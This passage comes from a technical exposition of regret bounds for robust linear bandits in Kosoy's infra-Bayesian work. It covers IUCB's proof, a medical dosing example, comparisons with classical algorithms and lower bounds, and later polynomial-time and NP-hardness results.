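If the average outcome is at distance $\delta$ from the solution space, the misfit of $\theta^*$ is at most $R\delta$. IUCB discards $\theta^*$ only when the misfit exceeds $\eta/\sqrt\tau$, which requires a distance of more than $\eta/(R\sqrt\tau)$. Substituting this distance for $\delta$ cancels $\tau$, so a mistake is no more likely in a long cycle than in a short one.

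The observations determine when a cycle begins and ends, so Kosoy sums the probability of a mistake over all $N(N+1)/2$ stretches of consecutive rounds. If $\eta$ is a large enough multiple of $R\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln(CD_WN)}$, the sum is so small that mistaken eliminations add almost nothing to expected regret. The learner must know the horizon $N$ in advance to choose $\eta$ this way.

### From distance to regret

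As long as the true hypothesis stays in the confidence set, optimism limits the regret of a cycle to $\tau$ times the distance from the average outcome $\bar y$ to the outcomes that the optimistic hypothesis allows. The stopping rule controls misfit, so Kosoy uses $S$ to convert a bound on misfit into a bound on this distance.

Let $p$ be the point of the solution space $L$ nearest to $\bar y$. If $p$ lies in $\mathcal D$, it is a permitted outcome and there is nothing to convert. Otherwise, the definition of $S$ puts $p$ within $\operatorname{dist}(p,\mathcal D)/S$ of a permitted outcome. Since $\bar y$ itself lies in $\mathcal D$, the distance from $p$ to $\mathcal D$ is at most $\|p-\bar y\|$. Going from $\bar y$ to $p$ and on to the permitted outcome gives

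$$\operatorname{dist}(\bar y,L\cap\mathcal D)\;\le\;(S^{-1}+1)\operatorname{dist}(\bar y,L).$$

The distance to $L$ is at most four times the misfit. With the stopping rule's limit on the misfit, a cycle therefore adds at most

$$8\,(S^{-1}+1)(D_Z+1)\,\eta\sqrt{\tau}\;+\;C$$

to regret, where $C$ covers the last round.

### Counting the cycles

To bound the number of cycles, Kosoy tracks the volume of the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing a given set) of the confidence set. The cut at the end of each cycle shrinks the set's greatest distance from the perfectly fitting vectors, along some direction in parameter space, by a factor of at least $2(D_Z+1)$.

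The factor has to grow with the dimension because a convex body can have a long tip that contains almost no volume. In a ten-dimensional cone with its base at height 0 and its tip at height 1, cutting off everything above height 1/2 removes only about 0.1% of the volume, whereas cutting at height 1/11 removes about 39%. Kosoy proves that for any convex body in $D$ dimensions, shrinking the greatest distance by a factor of $D+1$ leaves at most $1-1/e^2$ of the volume, or about 86%. The extra factor of 2 in the stopping rule allows for errors when the proof later passes to fewer dimensions.

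The volume cannot keep falling indefinitely while the set stays wide. The class starts inside a ball of radius $R$, and a convex set at least $2\lambda$ wide in every direction has a volume above a known minimum. At most about $6.9\,D_Z\ln(D_ZR/\lambda)$ cuts can therefore occur before the set becomes thinner than $2\lambda$ in some direction. Kosoy then ignores that direction, projects the set onto the remaining ones and repeats the count there. This can happen at most $D_Z$ times, so the number $M$ of informative cycles, those that shrink the volume of the set or its current projection in this way, satisfies

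$$M\;\le\;6.9\,D_Z^2\,\ln\frac{D_ZR}{\lambda}.$$

In all other cycles, either the whole confidence set is small or its largest misfit is at most $9D_Z^2\lambda$. These cycles may take up most of the run, but they add regret of order at most $S^{-1}D_Z^2\lambda$ per round. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt N$, their total regret is of order at most $S^{-1}D_Z^2\sqrt N$.

It remains to add up the informative cycles. Their lengths $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ sum to at most $N$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

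$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sqrt{\tau_k}\;\le\;\sqrt{MN}.$$

The bound contains $D_Z^2$ because $\sqrt M$ grows like $D_Z$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the stopping rule contributes a factor of $D_Z+1$. The choice of $\eta$ gives $R\,D_W^{5/6}$. The last round of each informative cycle adds at most $C$ to the regret, which gives the separate term $D_Z^2C$.

### A bound for a single run

A bound on expected regret still allows an occasional run with very high regret. Kosoy therefore also bounds the actual shortfall, meaning $N$ times the maximin value minus the total reward the learner receives. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and with $\eta$ adjusted to $\delta$, the shortfall is at most

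$$\tilde O\!\left(\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2D_W^{5/6}+C\right)\sqrt{N\ln\tfrac1\delta}\;+\;D_Z^2C\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, against any nature policy. The new term of order $C\sqrt N$ allows for bad luck, since even a learner that always plays the best arm can draw a run of poor outcomes. Asking for 99% certainty multiplies the main term by $\sqrt{\ln 100}$, or about 2.1.

### The medical example in numbers

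In Kosoy's example, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. The patient either has or lacks each of three symptoms, A, B and C, so there are eight possible outcomes. At doses $x$, symptom A has probability $f_A(x)+\theta_A\,g_A(x)$, where $f_A$ and $g_A$ are known functions and $\theta_A$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that depends on the patient. The probability of symptom C has the same form, with different functions and a different unknown number for each of the four combinations of A and B. The patient therefore has five unknown parameters, which stay the same from month to month.

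Nature controls the probability of symptom B, which can change every month and may depend on the doses, the patient's history and whether symptom A is present. The reward combines the severity of the symptoms with the cost and long-term risks of the medicines.

Each hypothesis fixes the probability of A, leaves B free and fixes the probability of C given A and B. By the rule for components in a fixed order, $S=1$. A similar rule bounds $R$ above by 12, which is twice the number of symptoms times the bound of 2 for each part. Each unknown parameter needs a two-dimensional space because the equations must be linear, so $D_Z=10$. There is one condition per unknown parameter, so $D_W=5$.

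With these values, the coefficient of $\sqrt N$ is $12\times10^2\times5^{5/6}$, or about 4,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the reward has a range of 2, regret can never exceed $2N$, even for a doctor who ignores all evidence. The simplified bound, $4{,}600\sqrt N$, is smaller than $2N$ only after about 5 million monthly rounds, or more than 400,000 years. (This arithmetic is not Kosoy's.) Including the constants and logarithms from the full theorem would raise the number to more than a trillion rounds.

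These figures show how loose the guarantee is, not how long IUCB would take to find good doses. The proof assumes that every informative cycle removes as little volume as possible and adds up worst cases that need not occur together. Kosoy's thesis also contains a bound for finite outcome sets, which is often better in cases like this one.

### Logarithmic regret when there is a gap

In a stochastic bandit with finitely many arms, regret can grow only logarithmically in $N$ if the best arm's mean reward exceeds every other arm's by a fixed gap. In an imprecise bandit, such a gap is not enough to ensure logarithmic regret, because nature can hold an inferior arm's reward just below the benchmark, for example by $1/\sqrt N$ per round. That shortfall may be too small for the learner to detect, but it adds up to $\sqrt N$ over $N$ rounds.

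The thesis obtains a bound of order $(\ln N)/g$ when a gap $g$ separates the hypotheses, and applies it to finite matrix games. A simple version of such a gap is the smallest difference between the maximin values of any two hypotheses:

$$g\;=\;\min_{\theta\ne\theta'}\,|V_\theta-V_{\theta'}|.$$

This version and the calculation below are illustrations that do not come from the thesis. The gap can be positive only for a finite list of hypotheses, because in a continuous family some values lie arbitrarily close together. In the earlier example with $H_{\text{high}}$ and $H_{\text{low}}$, whose maximin values are 0.4 and 0.38, the gap is 0.02.

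Suppose the true hypothesis is still in the confidence set. If the optimistic hypothesis is the true one, the learner is playing the best arm and expects no regret. Otherwise the optimistic hypothesis has a maximin value at least $g$ above the benchmark, so the learner falls short only if the average outcome is more than $g$ away from what that hypothesis permits. Write $b$ for $8(S^{-1}+1)(D_Z+1)\eta$. Before the last round of a cycle, the distance is at most $b/\sqrt\tau$, and the total shortfall is at most

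$$b\sqrt\tau-g\tau\;\le\;\frac{b^2}{4g}.$$

A long cycle now adds no more regret than a short one. Since $\eta^2$ grows like $\ln N$, each cycle adds regret of order at most $(\ln N)/g$. The number of cycles that add regret does not grow with $N$, because the learner incurs no more regret once the confidence set is thin enough to keep the distance below $g$. The total regret is therefore of order $(\ln N)/g$, up to a factor that is logarithmic in $1/g$.

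In a finite matrix game, the learner picks a row, nature picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the learner's expected reward. To keep the row hidden from nature, let each arm be a probability distribution over rows, and let the outcome record the row, the column and the reward. A hypothesis is then a payoff matrix, and its maximin value is the value of the game. Suppose there are two candidates:

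$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value of $P$ is 0 and the value of $Q$ is 1/3, so the gap is 1/3. If $P$ is true, IUCB starts with $Q$ and plays the top row with probability 2/3, which is optimal under $Q$. Against the left column, the learner earns 1/3 per round on average, more than the benchmark of 0. Nature can push the average below 0 only by playing the right column more than half the time. The top row and right column are then played together in more than a third of rounds. The matrices differ only in that entry, and IUCB soon discards $Q$ because the average reward there is −1 instead of 0.

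## How the bound compares with classical results, lower bounds and later work

IUCB's regret grows with $N$ at the best possible rate, up to logarithms, but in several special cases older algorithms have a much smaller factor in front of $\sqrt N$.

### Linear bandits and finitely many arms

For a stochastic linear bandit in $D$ dimensions, Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 that the optimistic algorithm Confidence Ball has regret $\tilde O(D\sqrt N)$, and that no algorithm can achieve a better order than $D\sqrt N$. In this case $R$, $S$, $D_W$ and $C$ are all constants, so IUCB's bound becomes $\tilde O(D^2\sqrt N)$, as Kosoy acknowledges. Average regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt N$, so IUCB's bound, which is $D$ times larger, needs $D^2$ times as many rounds to guarantee the same average.

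With finitely many arms, a learner can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, instead of IUCB. Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm, raises the weights of arms that have given high rewards, and draws arms at random in proportion to their weights. With $K$ arms, its regret against the best fixed arm is $\tilde O(\sqrt{KN})$. The same bound holds for Kosoy's regret. Under any nature policy, the history before each draw determines which distribution nature would choose for each arm, and so each arm's expected reward. The best arm under the true hypothesis $H$ has an expected reward of at least $V_H$ in every round, so Exp3's regret against $N\cdot V_H$ is at most its regret against that arm. Exp3 uses only the rewards and does not require knowledge of the hypothesis class.

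In the medical example, IUCB's bound was about $4{,}600\sqrt N$, omitting constants and logarithms. If the doctor considers ten doses of each of five medicines, there are 100,000 combinations, and Exp3's bound is about $316\sqrt N$ with the same factors omitted. Exp3's regret is measured only against the best combination on this grid. With eight medicines there are 100 million combinations, Exp3's bound rises to $10{,}000\sqrt N$, and IUCB's bound is smaller. IUCB is therefore mainly of interest when the arms form a continuum or a very large set.

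### Repeated games

For matrix games with $m$ rows, $k$ columns and unknown payoffs, O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband proposed Game UCB, which keeps an optimistic estimate of every entry and plays the optimal mixed strategy for the resulting matrix. Its regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{mkN})$. Exp3 has a better guarantee, $\tilde O(\sqrt{mN})$, although O'Donoghue and colleagues argued that Game UCB often does better empirically.

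IUCB's general bound is far worse than either. With Kosoy's parameter values for matrix games, it grows like $(mk)^{17/6}\sqrt N$. For a three-by-three game, that is about $500\sqrt N$, compared with $3\sqrt N$ for Game UCB. IUCB does better only over long horizons when a gap separates the candidate matrices, because its regret is then logarithmic in $N$.

Tian and colleagues studied Markov games, in which the players' moves also change a state that affects later payoffs. Their regret bound grows as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, and requires finitely many actions. Kosoy calls the two results incomparable because IUCB has the better rate and allows infinitely many arms but does not handle states.

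Appel and Kosoy later reduced the rate for such games to $\sqrt N$. For $N$ episodes of $\ell$ steps, with $s$ states and $a$ actions, their bound is $\tilde O(\ell\sqrt{s^3aN})$, provided that nature can always hold the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1. Tian and colleagues had earlier obtained $\tilde O(\ell^2(sa)^{1/3}N^{2/3})$ without that assumption, which accounts for one factor of $\ell$ in the difference. If we ignore that factor, constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller only after $s^7a$ episodes, or 20 million with ten states and two actions.

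### Lower bounds for $D_Z$, $S$ and $R$

In her thesis, Kosoy asks which parameters any bound of this kind must contain. $D_Z$ is one of them, by Dani, Hayes and Kakade's lower bound for linear bandits. That lower bound uses a family of problems in which only the dimension varies, so regret must grow at least linearly in $D_Z$.

For $S$, Kosoy constructs a class in which an equation behaves almost like an inequality. The arms are the unit vectors in $D$ dimensions. The outcome set is a cone whose base is a unit ball, and the reward is $x\cdot y$, where $y$ is the outcome's position across the cone, with $y=0$ at the tip. Each hypothesis has a unit vector $u$ and allows the mean outcomes that lie on a slightly tilted hyperplane. The hyperplane meets the base where $u\cdot y=\tfrac12$ and rises slowly above the part of the base where $u\cdot y<\tfrac12$. A small number $\alpha$ sets the tilt.

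Nature can satisfy such an equation by returning the tip of the cone with a probability of at most about $3\alpha$ in each round, and otherwise a point of the base with $u\cdot y\le\tfrac12$. If $\alpha=1/N$, the tip has about a 5% chance of never appearing in $N$ rounds. In that case, the learner has only the inequality $u\cdot y\le\tfrac12$ to use.

Learning from that inequality is slow. The best arm is $-u$, which guarantees about $-\tfrac12$. Nature can answer any arm $x$ with the outcome $-(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)x$, which costs the learner $\varepsilon$. The only hypotheses that forbid this answer are those whose best arm lies within an angle of about $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $x$. Each round therefore rules out a small patch of the sphere of hypotheses, and ruling out the whole sphere takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(D-1)/2}$ rounds. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $N^{-2/(D-1)}$, up to a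 constant, makes that longer than the game lasts, and the total regret is of order

$$N\varepsilon\;=\;N^{\frac{D-3}{D-1}}.$$

With $D=21$ this is $N^{0.9}$. In this class $1/S$ is at most of order $N$, so if a general bound has the form $f(1/S)\sqrt N$, then $f(t)$ must grow at least like $t^{0.4}$. Larger $D$ pushes this exponent towards $\tfrac12$, so $f(t)$ must grow faster than $t^a$ for every $a<\tfrac12$.

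Because of this lower bound, Kosoy cannot simply drop the assumption that credal sets come from equations. As $\alpha$ tends to 0, each hypothesis becomes an inequality that allows the part of a ball on one side of a plane. The exponent $(D-3)/(D-1)$ approaches 1 as $D$ grows, so no single exponent below 1 works for all of these classes. The result does not rule out good bounds for particular classes of inequalities, or a slower rate in each fixed dimension.

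The construction for $R$ hides a good arm among bad ones. The outcome set is a disc, the reward is minus the horizontal coordinate, and each hypothesis allows, for each arm, the mean outcomes on a line through the centre. For arms in a window of width about $1/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ large, the line is nearly vertical, so the learner can lose little. For most other arms it is nearly horizontal, and its direction depends so weakly on the hypothesis that noise obscures the window's location. In this construction, $S=1$ and $R$ is at most $\lambda+1$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than $\sqrt N$, regret is at least of order $\lambda/\sqrt N$, until it reaches order $N$. Regret is therefore linear in $N$ at $\lambda=N^{3/2}$, so the factor multiplying $\sqrt N$ must grow at least like $R^{1/3}$.

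IUCB's regret bound is linear in both $1/S$ and $R$, which leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds for each parameter. Kosoy found neither a lower bound that involves $D_W$ nor an upper bound without it, so whether the dependence on $D_W$ is necessary remains open.

### Reducing $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$

Appel and Kosoy removed one factor of $D_Z$ with a different algorithm. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced for problems where each hypothesis gives a single distribution per arm. Suppose the learner has a prediction for every arm and draws its next arm from a distribution $p$. Some hypotheses would produce data so close to the predictions that playing from $p$ could hardly distinguish them. The learner should do well under all of these, because it will not soon find out which is true. In its simplest form, the coefficient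 is the smallest worst-case regret over these hypotheses that any choice of $p$ can achieve.

Appel and Kosoy made three changes for credal sets:

- A hypothesis fits the predictions if the predicted distribution lies in its credal set or close to it. The credal set may contain many other distributions as well.
- The learner's expected reward comes from the predictions, because nature may be kinder than the worst case.
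- A hypothesis that fits poorly still counts, but with less weight.

Write $\hat\zeta(x)$ for the predicted distribution of arm $x$, $\hat r(x)$ for its expected reward, and $d$ for the distance from a distribution to the nearest member of a credal set. (They use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) The robust coefficient for these predictions is

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mu,p}\big[V_H-\hat r(x)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E_{\mu,p}\big[d(\hat\zeta(x),H(x))^2\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

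where $\mu$ assigns weights to hypotheses $H$ that add up to at most 1. If a hypothesis has a squared distance of $2\varepsilon^2$, for example, $\mu$ can give it a weight of one half. The coefficient of a class is the largest value over all possible predictions.

The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against predictions that conflict with it, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Predictions can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because its bettor would profit steadily and end up with more than the total wealth. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted, which is necessary because a prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if an arm is guaranteed to give at least 0.7 and always gives 0.8, a prediction of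 0.9 is too high but consistent with the guarantee in every round.

Regret is then at most about $2N$ times the coefficient, plus a term of order $\sqrt N$ for overestimated rewards. In the linear class with finitely many outcomes, the coefficient is at most of order $(S^{-1}+1)R\sqrt{D_WD_Z}\,\varepsilon$, up to a logarithm. The market's total error grows like $D_Z\ln N$, which allows $\varepsilon$ to be about $\sqrt{D_Z/N}$. Each of these steps contributes a factor of $\sqrt{D_Z}$, and the result is

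$$\tilde O\!\left(D_Z\,(S^{-1}+1)\,R\,\sqrt{D_WN}\right).$$

The bound now matches the classical one in its dependence on dimension, but it still contains $R$, $S$ and $D_W$. In the medical example, the coefficient of $\sqrt N$ falls from about 4,600 to about 270 by the same rough estimate. The bound then becomes informative after 18,000 monthly rounds instead of 5 million, but 18,000 months is still 1,500 years.

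The coefficient also applies far beyond linear classes. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm has a regret bound of the form $N^q$ with $q<1$. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power, and the learner can make accurate enough predictions, some algorithm has such a bound. The upper and lower bounds can be far apart, such as about $N^{3/4}$ and $N^{1/2}$ for a coefficient of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Appel and Kosoy do not give an efficient way to compute the algorithm's choices.

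### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave an algorithm with regret $\tilde O(\sqrt N)$ whose running time is polynomial in the horizon and the size of the problem. It applies to problems in which the arms and the possible expected outcomes each form a Euclidean ball and the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome. The equations must also have the form $Cy+Bx+d=0$, so the coefficients of the outcome $y$ do not depend on the arm $x$.

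This algorithm grows a set of familiar outcomes instead of shrinking a set of hypotheses as IUCB does. It combines each arm $x$ and outcome $y$ into one vector $w=(1,x,y)$. Under the true hypothesis, the vectors formed from arms and their permitted mean outcomes all lie in one unknown linear subspace. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, described by a matrix $V$, that stretches in the directions where it has already observed averages. The quantity $p_V(x,y)=w^{\top}V^{-1}w$ is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid and large for combinations unlike any observed so far.

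To choose an arm, the learner maximizes the score

$$\min_{y}\,\big[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\,p_V(x,y)\,\big],\qquad \lambda=\lceil\sqrt N\,\rceil.$$

This is a worst-case reward with a penalty on unfamiliar outcomes. The penalty makes the score optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers it much only if the learner has seen similar outcomes. The learner plays the arm for a block of rounds and tracks the average outcome $\bar y$. It ends the block once the number of rounds $n$ satisfies $n\,p_V(x,\bar y)\ge1$, then stretches the ellipsoid towards $\bar y$ and chooses an arm again.

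Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$, which cannot grow indefinitely, so the number of blocks is limited. With three-dimensional arms and two-dimensional outcomes, for example, at most about 74 blocks fit into 10,000 rounds. Each block adds regret of order $\lambda$ however long it lasts, and each round adds regret of order $1/\lambda$. The total is of order $\lambda\ln N+N/\lambda$, up to logarithms. Choosing $\lambda\approx\sqrt N$ balances the two terms and gives a bound of order $\sqrt N$, again up to logarithms. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, found this improvement on their earlier bound of order $N^{2/3}$.

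The full bound is quadratic in $1+1/S$, so it is worse than IUCB's for small $S$. It also grows with the dimension of the arms, but it does not contain $R$. Kosoy's lower bound for $R$ does not apply here because it uses equations whose outcome coefficients change with the arm.

The algorithm is fast because a ball of any dimension can be described by one quadratic constraint, whereas a cube needs more inequalities as the dimension grows. Maximizing the score involves an inner minimization, which convex duality turns into a maximization. This gives a single quadratic problem with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension, and a 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

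### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that this class cannot be broadened much before the problem becomes NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves one.

| Arms | Expected outcomes | Outcome coefficients | Learning with low regret |
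|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Same for every arm | Polynomial time |
| Simplex | Ball | Same for every arm | Polynomial time, with Exp3 on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | Same for every arm | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | Same for every arm | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Linear in the arm | NP-hard |

In the three hard cases, even planning (finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known) is hard. One could turn a fast learner into a fast planner by simulating the learner against the known hypothesis and returning a randomly chosen arm from those it played.

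In the polytope case, the arms can form a cube, with each arm assigning a number $x_i$ between −1 and 1 to every point $i$ in a network. Kosoy and Pathak choose the hypothesis so that an arm's guaranteed reward rises with the sum of $(x_i-x_j)^2$ over all pairs of points joined in the network. Some corner of the cube is a best arm. Each corner divides the points into two groups, those assigned −1 and those assigned 1, and the best corner separates as many joined pairs as possible. Finding that division is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

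When the outcome coefficients depend on the arm, planning is hard even if each arm permits only one mean outcome, in which case the difficulty does not come from the adversary.

Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. In another construction, each hypothesis is a secret group of $k$ points, and each arm is a guess at the group. An outcome gives every pair of points a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average over the pairs inside the guess. The hypothesis fixes the number at 1 for every pair in the secret group and lets nature choose the others. Planning is easy because anyone who knows the group can guess it and earn 1. But nature can take a network that contains a clique, a group of $k$ points that are all joined to one another, and in every round give joined pairs 1 and other pairs 0. If the secret group is such a clique, a learner with low regret must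 find a clique of that size, which is again NP-hard.

These results matter for Kosoy's own examples, because a problem with finitely many outcomes has a simplex as its outcome set. The medical example is one such problem, so it lies outside the class that Kosoy and Pathak can solve efficiently. A case with three symptoms and a few medicines could still be tractable, because NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as the dimensions grow.

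After the 2025 paper, Kosoy described the thesis as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impossible amount of data, and left open whether algorithms for linear models would have a place in the eventual theory. The test was mathematical, and the thesis contains no experiments. Kosoy also remarked that the robust version still lacked an efficient algorithm, probably only because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for balls with linear rewards, but their hardness results show that lack of effort is not the only obstacle in neighbouring cases.
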